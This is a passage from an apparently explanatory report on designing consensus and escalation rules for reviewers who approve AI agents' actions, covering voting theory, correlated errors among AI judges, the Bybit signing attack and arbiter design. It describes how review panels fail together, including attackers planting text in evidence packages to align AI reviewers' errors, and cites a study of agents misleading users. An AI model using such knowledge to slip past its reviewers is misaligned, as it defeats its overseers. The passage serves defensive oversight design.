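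An organisation that can't agree on a cost can set a ceiling on misses and then choose the rule with the fewest false blocks. With a ceiling of 1%, the rule is 3-of-3 for a panel of three and 4-of-5 for a panel of five. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies both methods to an automatic guard that either allows an agent's action or sends it to a human. Using 125 hand-labelled actions, it finds the threshold with the lowest expected cost, and the one with the fewest false alarms among those that miss no dangerous actions. But only 83 of the actions were dangerous, so a guard with a true miss rate of 1% would still catch them all about 43% of the time.

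In two papers from 1986 and 1988, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same choice for organisations that select investment projects. In a polyarchy, as they called it, a project goes ahead if either of two managers accepts it, and in a hierarchy, only if both do. The polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones. They then studied committees of any size with any required number of approvals, and found that a committee should require more approvals when the projects it receives are worse. The formula for k has the same property, since the prior odds of harm appear next to L.

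Sah and Stiglitz also counted the cost of evaluation. In a hierarchy, the second manager looks only at projects the first has accepted. Reviewing in sequence like this would save little time at an approval gate, because one reviewer accepts 9,425 of the 10,000 migrations. The second reviewer would also know the first reviewer's verdict.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the best-known argument for larger panels in 1785. Suppose a group chooses by majority vote between a right and a wrong answer, and each member independently picks the right one with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and approaches 1. If p is below one half, enlarging the group this way makes the majority less likely to be right.

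Reviewers at a gate may approve harmful actions and block safe ones at different rates, so the condition has to change. In a very large panel, about 20% of reviewers would approve a harmful migration and about 95% would approve a safe one. Any rule that requires a share of approvals between those two figures would make almost no errors once the panel was large enough. A majority rule does this, but requiring every reviewer's approval or only one reviewer's approval does not. With ten reviewers, requiring all ten approvals blocks 40% of safe migrations, and requiring only one approves 89% of harmful ones.

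The condition also fails if most reviewers approve harmful actions. In Anthropic's trial with planted commands, human approvers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. A majority vote of three such people, judging independently, would refuse about 5%. The AI judges in *Beyond Consensus* were similarly lenient, and a majority vote caught only 19.2% of invalid outputs. A "minority veto", where a few votes of "invalid" were enough to reject an output, raised this to 30.9% while still accepting 95.5% of valid outputs. A better rule can make more use of the few objections that reviewers raise, but it can't help when nobody objects.

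Larger panels also disagree more often, even when they work well, so a high rate of splits doesn't mean that a panel is failing. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often a panel of independent advisers would split with at least two votes on each side. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet the panel splits in about 61%. If the advisers are right less than 80% of the time, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to have a correct majority.

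A narrow result is still weaker evidence than a clear one. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8–6. In Sasahara and colleagues' model, an 8–6 vote is exactly as strong as a 2–0 vote, because opposite votes cancel. Votes on the migration don't cancel this way, because a rejection is stronger evidence than an approval. The chance of harm is 0.04% after a 2–0 vote to approve and 0.15% after a 3–1 vote.

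### Weights and vetoes

If some reviewers are more accurate than others, giving everyone one vote wastes information. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that, for independent voters who each have a single accuracy p, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right, ln(p/(1 − p)). This follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds from independent votes, and multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

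Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time. The weights are 2.20 for the expert and 0.85 for each of the others, so the others overrule the expert only if all four disagree. The weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time. A simple majority is right 89% of the time, which is slightly worse than the expert alone.

When a reviewer's miss rate and false-block rate differ, their approvals and rejections need different weights. For the migration, the weights are 1.56 for an approval and 2.77 for a rejection. If an approver refuses only 13.6% of harmful requests and wrongly rejects 5% of safe ones, their approval multiplies the odds of harm by 0.91 and their rejection multiplies them by 2.7. Their approval should therefore count for almost nothing, but a rejection still deserves attention.

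Accuracy is hard to measure in practice because harmful requests are rare, so an organisation has to plant some to estimate a reviewer's miss rate. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that weights AI reviewers' votes by their past reliability and expertise, adjusts the weights for the calibrated certainty of each vote, and requires a higher total for riskier actions. It also has vetoes and limits how many reviewers can share a model family. In tests on invented infrastructure changes, the system approved 0.3% of the unsafe ones, compared with 18.5% for a single AI reviewer. If three independent reviewers each had a miss rate of 18.5% and all had to approve, 0.6% would get through. The 0.3% excludes ambiguous changes, which reviewers would find hardest, and it reflects the whole system, so it is weak evidence about weighting in particular.

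Unequal weights can help even when all members are equally capable. The political scientist Takagi shows this for groups whose members must spend effort to find the answer. With equal votes, each member may leave that work to the others. A member whose vote is more likely to decide the matter has more reason to read the script.

A veto is an extreme form of weighting. If a 2-of-3 gate gives one of its three equally able reviewers a veto, the miss rate falls from 10.4% to 7.2%, but the false-block rate rises from 0.7% to 5.2%. The veto changes the result only when its holder rejects and the other two approve, so each miss it prevents adds 140 false blocks, the same ratio as under unanimity.

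At L = 25, a veto is worthwhile only if its holder's rejection multiplies the odds of harm by about 90 or more. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful migrations and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones just meets that standard. One who catches 99% and wrongly rejects 5% does not, because 0.99/0.05 is only about 20. The veto should therefore go to someone who rarely rejects safe migrations, even if they miss some harmful ones. Prifti and colleagues give a similar role to "blockers", which stop an action however many reviewers approve. Blockers cover conflicts that only a human can resolve, such as a specification that contradicts a known requirement. For the migration, the lack of a tested backup would be a good reason for a veto.

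### Strategic voting under unanimity

All of these calculations assume that reviewers vote according to what they see in the script. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argue that honest, intelligent people may not do so if the rule is unanimity. Their model is a jury that convicts only if every juror votes to convict. The argument has these steps:

1. Each juror has a private impression of the evidence, which is right more often than not.
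2. The jurors want the same outcome and agree on how bad each kind of error is.
3. They vote without talking, and anything short of unanimity acquits the defendant.
4. A juror's vote therefore changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict.
5. A juror who cares only about the verdict should vote as if this were the case, since otherwise the vote makes no difference.
6. If the others vote according to their impressions, then in this case they all think the defendant is guilty. Together, their impressions outweigh one impression of innocence.
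7. So a juror who privately thinks the defendant innocent should vote to convict.

If every juror with an impression of innocence always voted to convict, the votes would contain no information and nobody would have a reason to follow them. So in the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by changing strategy alone, these jurors vote to convict only some of the time.

In the model, this makes wrongful convictions more likely. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, jurors are right 70% of the time, and they consider convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The model predicts that a jury of three convicts an innocent defendant 14% of the time, a jury of six 19% and a jury of twelve 21%. If jurors simply voted according to their impressions, the risk would be 2.7% with three jurors and practically zero with twelve. Under unanimity, the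 risk never falls to zero, however large the jury, which *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox".

At an approval gate, approving a harmful action is like convicting an innocent defendant. Suppose the gate uses 3-of-3 and a reviewer finds the migration suspicious. Their rejection changes the result only if the other two approve, and two approvals and one rejection imply a 0.7% chance of harm. At L = 25, the migration should run if that chance is below 3.8%, so the reviewer has a reason to approve. In equilibrium, suspicious reviewers approve 35% of the time, and the gate lets through 11.2% of harmful migrations and blocks 9.4% of safe ones. With honest votes, 2-of-3 does better on both counts, letting through 10.4% of harmful migrations and blocking 0.7% of safe ones.

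But if L is above 140, a 0.7% chance of harm is enough to justify blocking, and the suspicious reviewer should reject. 3-of-3 is the best rule in exactly this range. Strategic voting therefore undermines unanimity at this gate only when a more lenient rule would be best by the reviewers' own weighting of misses and false blocks. That becomes a danger when the organisation weighs them differently. A company might require unanimity because it considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false block, while its engineers, who want the work to continue, act as if the ratio were 25.

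Other researchers have challenged step 3. In 49 states, a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict, so a jury that can't agree is hung rather than acquitting (Povilonis, 2026). Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added the possibility of a mistrial to the model and found that honest voting is then an equilibrium under fairly general conditions. In that equilibrium, unanimity also produces fewer errors than any other rule. He reached the same conclusions when jurors could communicate before voting. Feddersen was less optimistic about discussion, and told Chen (2002), in *Judging the Jury Vote*, that unanimity seemed to encourage it less than people had thought.

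Escalation works somewhat like a mistrial. If a lone rejection sends the migration to an arbiter instead of blocking it, a suspicious reviewer has less to lose by voting honestly. At L = 25, when the other two reviewers approve, review by an arbiter who makes no mistakes is worthwhile if the loss from the extra review is less than about 18% of the loss from a false block. Escalation therefore helps only if it is quick, taking less than about 11 minutes if a false block means an hour's delay.

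*A theory of hung juries and informative voting* (Kojima and Takagi, 2010) identifies another limit. If jurors in a retrial know that an earlier jury was hung, honest voting can't be an equilibrium under any rule unless jurors are equally accurate about guilty and innocent defendants. The migration's reviewers fail this condition because they are right about 80% of harmful scripts and 95% of safe ones. Escalating to a second panel that knows about the split could therefore bring back the problem of strategic voting. The result does not obviously apply to a single arbiter, who has no other votes to consider.

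Experiments support the argument's claim about individuals more than its conclusion about groups. Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested groups of three and six in the laboratory (*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, 2000). Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted for the equivalent of conviction against their own information, roughly as the theory predicts. But the groups made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule.

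Blind approvers meet some of the argument's premises better than jurors do, because they vote without talking. Hiding the verdicts doesn't help, because a reviewer who knows the decision rule can work out how the others must have voted for the reviewer's own vote to matter, and in effect copies approvals without seeing them. Showing the votes wouldn't solve the problem in theory either, since Eddie Dekel and Michele Piccione proved in 2000 that the same predictions hold when people vote one after another. In the paired experiments in *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, however, people did behave differently in the two situations.

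The premise that reviewers care only about the outcome fits an approval gate less well than a jury. A juror's vote is usually secret, but the gate logs each approver's name and verdict. An engineer who approves a script despite suspecting it, and whose suspicion proves correct, will have to explain the approval to an auditor. This gives reviewers a strong reason to vote honestly, although it may also lead them to reject scripts only to avoid blame. The organisation can further reduce the temptation to vote against one's own judgment by asking each reviewer whether the script is safe, instead of whether it should run.

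### Approve, reject or escalate

A rule with only two outcomes has to treat a 2–1 vote the same way as either 3–0 or 1–2, although the chances of harm are very different. The rule in He and Yu's *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* has three outcomes. The system checks the conditions in this order:

1. Reject if anyone with a veto rejects, or if at least r reviewers reject.
2. Otherwise, approve if at least k reviewers approve.
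3. Otherwise, escalate.

Reviewers can also abstain, which counts towards neither threshold. Because the rejection test comes first, a large panel that meets both thresholds at once rejects the action. If nobody abstains or has a veto, the rule escalates some votes only when k + r is greater than n + 1. A panel of three with k = 2 and r = 2 never escalates, and is an ordinary 2-of-3 rule. The running example shows how the choice of thresholds changes the results:

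| Thresholds | Approved (harmful) | Escalated (harmful) | Rejected (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, r = 2 | 9,839 (10.4) | 0 | 161 (72) |
| k = 3, r = 2 | 8,489 (0.8) | 1,350 (9.6) | 161 (72) |
| k = 2, r = 3 | 9,839 (10.4) | 109 (38.4) | 52 (1) |
| k = 3, r = 3 | 8,489 (0.8) | 1,459 (48.0) | 52 (1) |

With k = 3 and r = 2, the arbiter examines about 140 migrations for each harmful one. With k = 2 and r = 3, the arbiter has far less work, and about one escalated migration in three is harmful. The 2-of-3 rule would have rejected all 109 of these escalated migrations. If they are escalated instead, the arbiter can approve the 71 safe ones but may also approve some of the 38 harmful ones. At L = 25, an arbiter who misses more than about 7% of the harmful ones does more harm than good, even before counting the time spent.

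He and Yu tested their prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, and it blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A system that only checked requests against written policy let 336 of them through. However, the unsafe requests were of types the researchers had chosen in advance, such as outdated information or a missing dependency check, and a gate that escalated everything would also have scored 100%. He and Yu describe the result as a test of whether the system enforced its rules, not whether the rules were right. The 200 cases in which an evaluator returned malformed output are more informative. If one evaluator's approval had been enough, 61 of them would have gone ahead.

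Prifti and colleagues add the option of sending the action back to the agent for repair. If an action gets too few approvals but no blocker, the agent tries to fix the problem and the reviewers judge the new version under the same rule. After a set number of attempts, a human decides. The limit is important because every attempt gives the reviewers another chance to miss a harmful action. If a script remained harmful through three versions and the reviewers judged each one afresh, it would get past a 2-of-3 rule 28% of the time, compared with 10.4% for a single attempt.

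## Errors that blind reviewers still share

The miss rates calculated for the consensus rules hold only if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and blind review can't guarantee that. Two engineers who have never discussed a migration can both overlook the same faulty condition. Error correlation (ρ) measures how much reviewers tend to err on the same cases. It is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always err together.

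### Why separate reviewers make the same mistake

Reviewers who don't influence each other can still make the same mistakes, because some scripts are harder to review than others. Suppose a third of harmful migrations contain a subtle fault that each reviewer misses 60% of the time, and the rest contain obvious faults that nobody misses. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 0.20, as in the running example. But two blind reviewers both miss 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the subtle faults, which is 12% of all harmful migrations. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both miss only 4% of harmful migrations.

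Reviewers may also have learned the same wrong thing. Engineers who joined the company together may all believe that a status code means "closed" when it also covers paused accounts. Two reviewers that run the same language model have the same knowledge. Even models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some start from the same base model.

Blind reviewers can also share an error because they all receive the same evidence package. If the tool that counts affected rows has a bug, or a summary describes the live database as a test copy, even careful reviewers will all reach the same wrong conclusion. Suppose this happens with 5% of harmful migrations and no reviewer looks beyond the summary. Then adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 5%.

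### What shared errors cost

If two reviewers each miss a harmful action with probability m, unrelated mistakes would make both miss it with probability m². The correlation ρ is the excess over m², divided by the largest excess possible, m(1 − m). Therefore:

P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With m = 0.20, the probability that both reviewers approve a harmful migration is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, or 0.12 at ρ = 0.5. A second reviewer who copies the first half the time also produces 0.12, because the copying formula is the same with c in place of ρ. But blinding removes only the copying. If a gate has both problems, with ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, both reviewers approve 16% of harmful migrations. Blinding reduces this to 12%, still three times the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

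A ρ near 0.5 is realistic for some human checkers. The detection rates in the 2026 trial of nurses' double-checks imply a ρ of about 0.49, if having a partner didn't make either nurse less careful.

For larger panels, the effective number of reviewers is the number of independent reviewers whose average judgment would be as precise as the panel's:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, three reviewers are equivalent to 1.5 independent ones, and ten are equivalent to 1.8. The effective number stays below 1/ρ, or 2 here, no matter how many reviewers are added.

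The formula is exact for averages, such as the mean of several risk scores, if every pair of reviewers is equally correlated. It is only a rough guide to votes, because ρ measures the correlation between two reviewers and a vote depends on how the whole panel errs together. The table shows the share of harmful migrations that three kinds of panel approve. In the middle column, a third of the migrations are hard, as above. In the last column, a common cause gives all the reviewers the same verdict half the time, and they judge independently the rest of the time. Both of these panels have ρ = 0.5.

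| Rule | Unrelated mistakes | Hard cases | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2-of-2 | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| 2-of-3 | 10.4% | 21.6% | 15.2% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.8% | 7.2% | 10.4% |

When some cases are hard, a 2-of-3 vote misses slightly more faults than a single reviewer. Most reviewers miss a subtle fault, so a majority vote misses it even more often. Requiring unanimous approval works better, and with five reviewers the miss rate falls to 2.6%. If the shared errors have a common cause, however, the miss rate can never fall below 10%. An organisation therefore needs to know why its reviewers err together before it decides whether to add more.

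### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a computer follows the majority of their outputs. The method's expected reliability depends on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss the work, so they were about as separate as blind reviewers.

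Every program had to pass 200 tests and then ran on a million more. All of them were right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If the failures had been unrelated, this would have happened on about 126 tests, given how often each program failed. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

Programs written at different universities failed on the same inputs, so a shared teacher can't be the whole explanation. Four of the programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding makes this go wrong in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They tested only one small problem, and concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some supporters of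 N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They tested 48 programs in three languages, written by five coding tools running models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

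Majority voting still reduced failures. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. If the failures had been unrelated, the average for groups of three would have been below one. The worst program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419. Voting therefore corrected errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two of them shared.

### How alike language models' mistakes are

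*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

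These percentages are not values of ρ. A gate has only one wrong answer for a harmful migration, so two reviewers who are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often both are wrong at once. Still, models that picked the same wrong option out of three probably shared a misconception.

A reviewer can also have the same misconceptions as the agent. When Kim and colleagues had models judge other models' answers, the judges overrated models weaker than themselves because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same ones. The effect was larger for models from the judge's own company. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent may therefore approve a faulty condition for the same reason the agent wrote it.

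Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. If two equally accurate models each choose between two answers, the similarity score is exactly ρ. Among 130 models, similarity rose with capability, even though only models from different developers were compared. Judge models also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a more capable Llama model's. These are correlations among models that are now old, and the tests didn't involve approving actions. If the trend has continued, the strongest current models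 would be the least independent reviewers.

Newer measurements also find strong dependence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Part of that correlation comes from the unpredictability of the events. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads make identical errors however it lands, even though they share no misconception.

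The nine AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.39, which makes them worth 2.2 independent judges. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. The judges had to say how one sentence relates to another, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But ambiguity can't explain most of the correlation. The nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80% of the people agreed, and 2.0 on a different test with definite answers.

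### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft in history. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

The money stolen in the Bybit hack was in a wallet whose transactions needed approval from at least three people. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that the attackers tampered with the web interface the signers used to review transactions. The interface showed what looked like a routine internal transfer, but the signers were approving a request that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said that all the signers had seen the same false display, according to CertiK's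 *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*.

Hiding the signers' verdicts from each other would not have corrected that display, and a fourth signer would probably have believed it too. The signers seem to have approved one after another, so later ones may also have checked less carefully because colleagues had already signed, but the theft could have succeeded without that.

A second source of evidence might have helped. The signers had a separate hardware device, but Communications of the ACM reports that they approved the transaction without checking its full details there. For a migration, a second screen outside the attacker's control would provide the same check, but only if the reviewers read it.

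### Using different models

The most obvious remedy is to choose reviewers from different model families. Song (2026) tested this in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one such session and a review by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

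If the mixed pair's misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found 64% of the errors. The counts imply a ρ of about 0.31. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair (52% against 57% on the pieces where every review succeeded), and the difference could be due to chance. Some of the gain may therefore have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. A program determined which errors each review had found, and nobody checked its results by hand.

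The best reviewer may depend on the material. A fresh session of the model that wrote the code scored higher than every outside model at reviewing it, but all the outside models did better on tutorials. The outside models also raised their own false alarms, such as flagging a real tool as nonexistent.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared 12 models on 224 programming problems. Groups of different models shared fewer failures than groups drawn from one model. But voting brought less than half the improvement expected if failures were independent, and no group beat the best single model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Rewording the prompt didn't help the nine judges either, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

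Among the nine judges, pairs from different companies were almost as correlated (ρ of 0.39) as pairs from the same company (about 0.44). The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a ρ of 0.60. He and Yu assume a high correlation, up to ρ = 1, between reviewers from one model family unless measurements show otherwise. That is a sensible default, but it would be a mistake to assume a low correlation between different families. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring ρ, and measuring it again after every model update. It also points out that mixing models can't correct a faulty specification that all of them follow.

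Giving less weight to reviewers whose errors overlap can help a little. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) reports that this beat a majority vote of three AI judges. But with the nine judges, the best reliable weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and that of an independent panel. Changing the weights also cannot recover a fault that every reviewer missed.

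### Using different evidence, questions and kinds of reviewer

Giving reviewers different sources of evidence guards more directly against a misleading summary. One reviewer of the migration could use the gate's row count while another runs a read-only query on a recent copy of the database. Both must still judge the same frozen script. The gate can send everyone a common package, check its hash as before, and let each reviewer add evidence from a separate source. Two dashboards that read the same log don't count as separate sources, because an error in the log could mislead both reviewers.

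AI reviewers can also share a bad prompt. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated reviewers with equal error rates but different kinds of dependence between their errors. A vote of five reviewers raised accuracy from 66% to 77% when their errors were independent, and to 71% when a shared prompt caused some of the errors. In the worst case, where an adversary aligned the errors, the vote lowered accuracy to 65%. An attacker who can place text in the evidence package may be able to cause similarly aligned errors among the reviewers that read it.

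Reviewers could also answer different questions, which makes them less likely to all concentrate on the same detail. One might check whether the condition matches only closed accounts, another whether the backup can be restored, and a third whether anyone with authority asked for the deletion. However, each question then has only one reviewer, so nobody else would catch what that reviewer misses. A 2-of-3 rule is also unsuitable, because two people who never looked at the backup could outvote the one who did. Either each reviewer needs a veto on their own question, or at least two reviewers need to check each question.

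Mixed panels of people and AI models are promising, but the evidence for them is indirect. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* estimates that panels of human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent people, roughly twice the figure for the AI panel. This comparison is biased towards the humans because the answer key was the majority view of the same annotators, so a misconception shared by most of them would have counted as the right answer. Adding a human reviewer also helps little if that person asks an AI model to summarise the script and then judges the summary. Human reviewers can also all make the same error, as the Bybit signers did.

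### Detecting dependence from too few splits

Independent reviewers disagree at a predictable rate, so a panel that disagrees less often may be making shared errors. Sasahara and colleagues call the shortfall a "dissent deficit". Their test has three steps:

1. Estimate the reviewers' accuracy and calculate how often an independent panel would split.
2. Measure how often the real panel splits.
3. If it splits less often, allow for chance, differences in difficulty and differences between reviewers. A remaining shortfall is evidence of dependence.

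In one simulation of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, independent panels had at least two votes on each side in 95% of cases. This fell to 63% in a strongly correlated panel, where all 14 advisers were wrong together about once in 66 cases, compared with once in 20 million for independent advisers.

A split with two votes on each side requires at least four reviewers. With three, any disagreement can count as a split. Whenever three reviewers split, two of the three pairs disagree, so the chance of a split is one and a half times the chance that a given pair disagrees. If the reviewers have the same error rates, the chance of a split on a harmful action is:

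3m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

For safe actions, f replaces m, and ρ is the correlation between false blocks. In the running example, independent reviewers would split on 48 harmful and 1,411 safe migrations, or 1,459 of the 10,000 requests. If ρ is 0.5 for both kinds of error, the total halves to about 729.

But almost all of these splits concern safe migrations. If the reviewers' false blocks were unrelated but all three always missed the same harmful scripts, the total would fall only from 1,459 to 1,411, a drop too small to distinguish from chance. A log of ordinary requests therefore mostly measures whether reviewers share false blocks, but the organisation is probably more worried about shared misses.

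Calculating the expected split rate also requires knowing the reviewers' error rates. If f is really 0.04 instead of 0.05, independent reviewers would split about 1,188 times, and someone who assumed 0.05 would wrongly infer a ρ of about 0.19. In larger panels, a normal split rate doesn't prove independence. Sasahara and colleagues construct a four-member panel that splits 40% of the time, compared with 26% for an independent panel, even though its members' errors are positively correlated.

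Wang showed that copying and shared errors can leave identical records, so even a real shortfall of split verdicts doesn't identify its cause. At a gate that is supposed to be blind, too few splits could mean that the reviewers think alike or that they can see each other's verdicts.

### Detecting dependence with planted cases

A company can measure shared misses directly by planting harmful actions in a test environment, where they can do no damage. Suppose it plants 200 faulty migration scripts, and two reviewers judge each one blind. Each reviewer misses 40. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss about 8 scripts. If both miss 24, then P(both miss) is 0.12, and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is (0.12 − 0.04) ÷ 0.16 = 0.5. The company can use a separate set of safe migrations to measure the correlation between false blocks.

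In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the estimate stabilised after about 200 labelled items. That is a reasonable starting point, but reviewers who rarely miss anything need to be tested on more cases, because they will seldom miss the same one. He and Yu would also use past cases that have since been resolved and the results of simulated attacks.

The estimate applies only to cases like the ones planted. If every planted fault is blatant, reviewers will catch them all and the test can't measure ρ. If one AI model writes all the faults, it may leave out the kinds it can't recognise, which a reviewer running the same model would probably miss too. People who know the database should therefore write some of the cases, and others can come from real incidents. Some cases should pair a harmful script with a false summary, because a test that shows reviewers only accurate evidence can't establish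 whether they would all trust the same false display.

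## What happens when reviewers disagree

When blind reviewers split over a migration, at least one of them is wrong, and the votes alone don't show which. Escalation passes the undecided action to an arbiter, either another reviewer or a higher authority. The gate keeps the action on hold until the arbiter decides.

A split deserves this extra attention because an action that divides reviewers is much more likely to be harmful than one they all approve. In the running example with three reviewers, a migration has about a 0.01% chance of being harmful if all three approve it and a 3.3% chance if they disagree.

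The right response also depends on why the reviewers disagreed. If one reviewer spotted a faulty condition that the others overlooked, the script needs another look. If one knew something that was missing from the evidence package, a query is needed. If they read the policy differently, for example on whether an account closed yesterday counts as closed, someone with authority has to settle what the policy means.

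### From split to decision

Suppose two reviewers approve the migration and the third rejects it, because the condition might match paused accounts. The escalation could run like this:

1. Apply the trigger. A rule fixed in advance sends the migration to the arbiter. Neither the agent nor the requester has a say.
2. Hold the action. The script stays frozen, and the requester sees only "under further review". If the requester knew who had objected, they could press that person to give in.
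3. Prepare the package. The arbiter gets the evidence the reviewers had, marked with the same hash, and the question in dispute: does the condition match paused accounts?
4. Decide. The arbiter can approve, reject or choose something in between. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six alternatives to a plain yes or no: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. The arbiter might defer the migration until someone has tested the backup. A modified script needs new verdicts, as usual.
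5. Record the decision. The log keeps the original verdicts next to the arbiter's decision and reasons, so that an auditor can see who was overruled.
6. Report back. The reviewers learn what the arbiter decided and, later, how the migration turned out. The outcome matters more than the decision, because the arbiter can be wrong, and a reviewer who was right but overruled may otherwise learn to stop objecting.

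### What should trigger an escalation

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any split | Two reviewers approve and one rejects | Most escalated actions are safe |
| A veto | The database's owner says there is no tested backup | Depends on one person noticing |
| Low confidence | A reviewer approves but reports being unsure | Confident mistakes get through |
| A missing verdict | An AI reviewer returns unreadable output | A faulty reviewer can flood the arbiter |
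| A risk class | Every deletion of more than 10,000 customer records | The arbiter sees many routine cases |

Only escalation by risk class reliably catches an action that every reviewer wrongly and confidently approves. An organisation can also escalate actions on which reviewers disagree, and keep the risk class small enough for the arbiter to handle.

A missing verdict needs its own category. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge decide three times whether an agent had misled its user. They sent disagreements for review and counted abstentions and judge errors separately from findings of honesty. If an approval gate logs these categories separately, its operators can tell whether real disagreements or a faulty reviewer are filling the arbiter's queue.

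Some organisations escalate unanimous rejections as well as splits. In Norway's breast cancer screening programme, two radiologists score each mammogram independently, and a consensus meeting discusses every woman whom at least one of them flagged. Escalating unanimous flags makes sense there because most women whom both radiologists flag turn out not to have cancer. In the running example, 51 of the 52 migrations that all three reviewers reject are harmful, so an arbiter would be right to overturn only one of them.

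### Who should decide

The simplest arbiter is another blind reviewer with the same skills as the first two. If two reviewers judge each migration and a third judges only those they disagree on, the error rates are exactly the same as in a 2-of-3 vote. The probability of a miss is m² + 2m(1 − m)m, or 10.4%, under either rule. But the third reviewer judges only 973 migrations instead of 10,000, so the total falls from 30,000 reviews to 20,973.

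The gate can also return the action to the original reviewers for discussion, which is quick when one of them overlooked something. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a related arrangement in German breast screening, where an AI system prompted radiologists to look again at suspicious mammograms they had read as normal. The alert appeared for 2,233 of 260,739 examinations. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women in those cases had cancer.

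A senior arbiter brings more experience. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* describes an Australian programme in which a third, highly experienced reader settles disagreements. A committee can include people who know the database, the backup system and the customers, but it takes longer to convene, and its members may follow whoever speaks first. Cooper and colleagues analysed a trial in which 13 of the 46 English centres used a third reader and 33 used a group.

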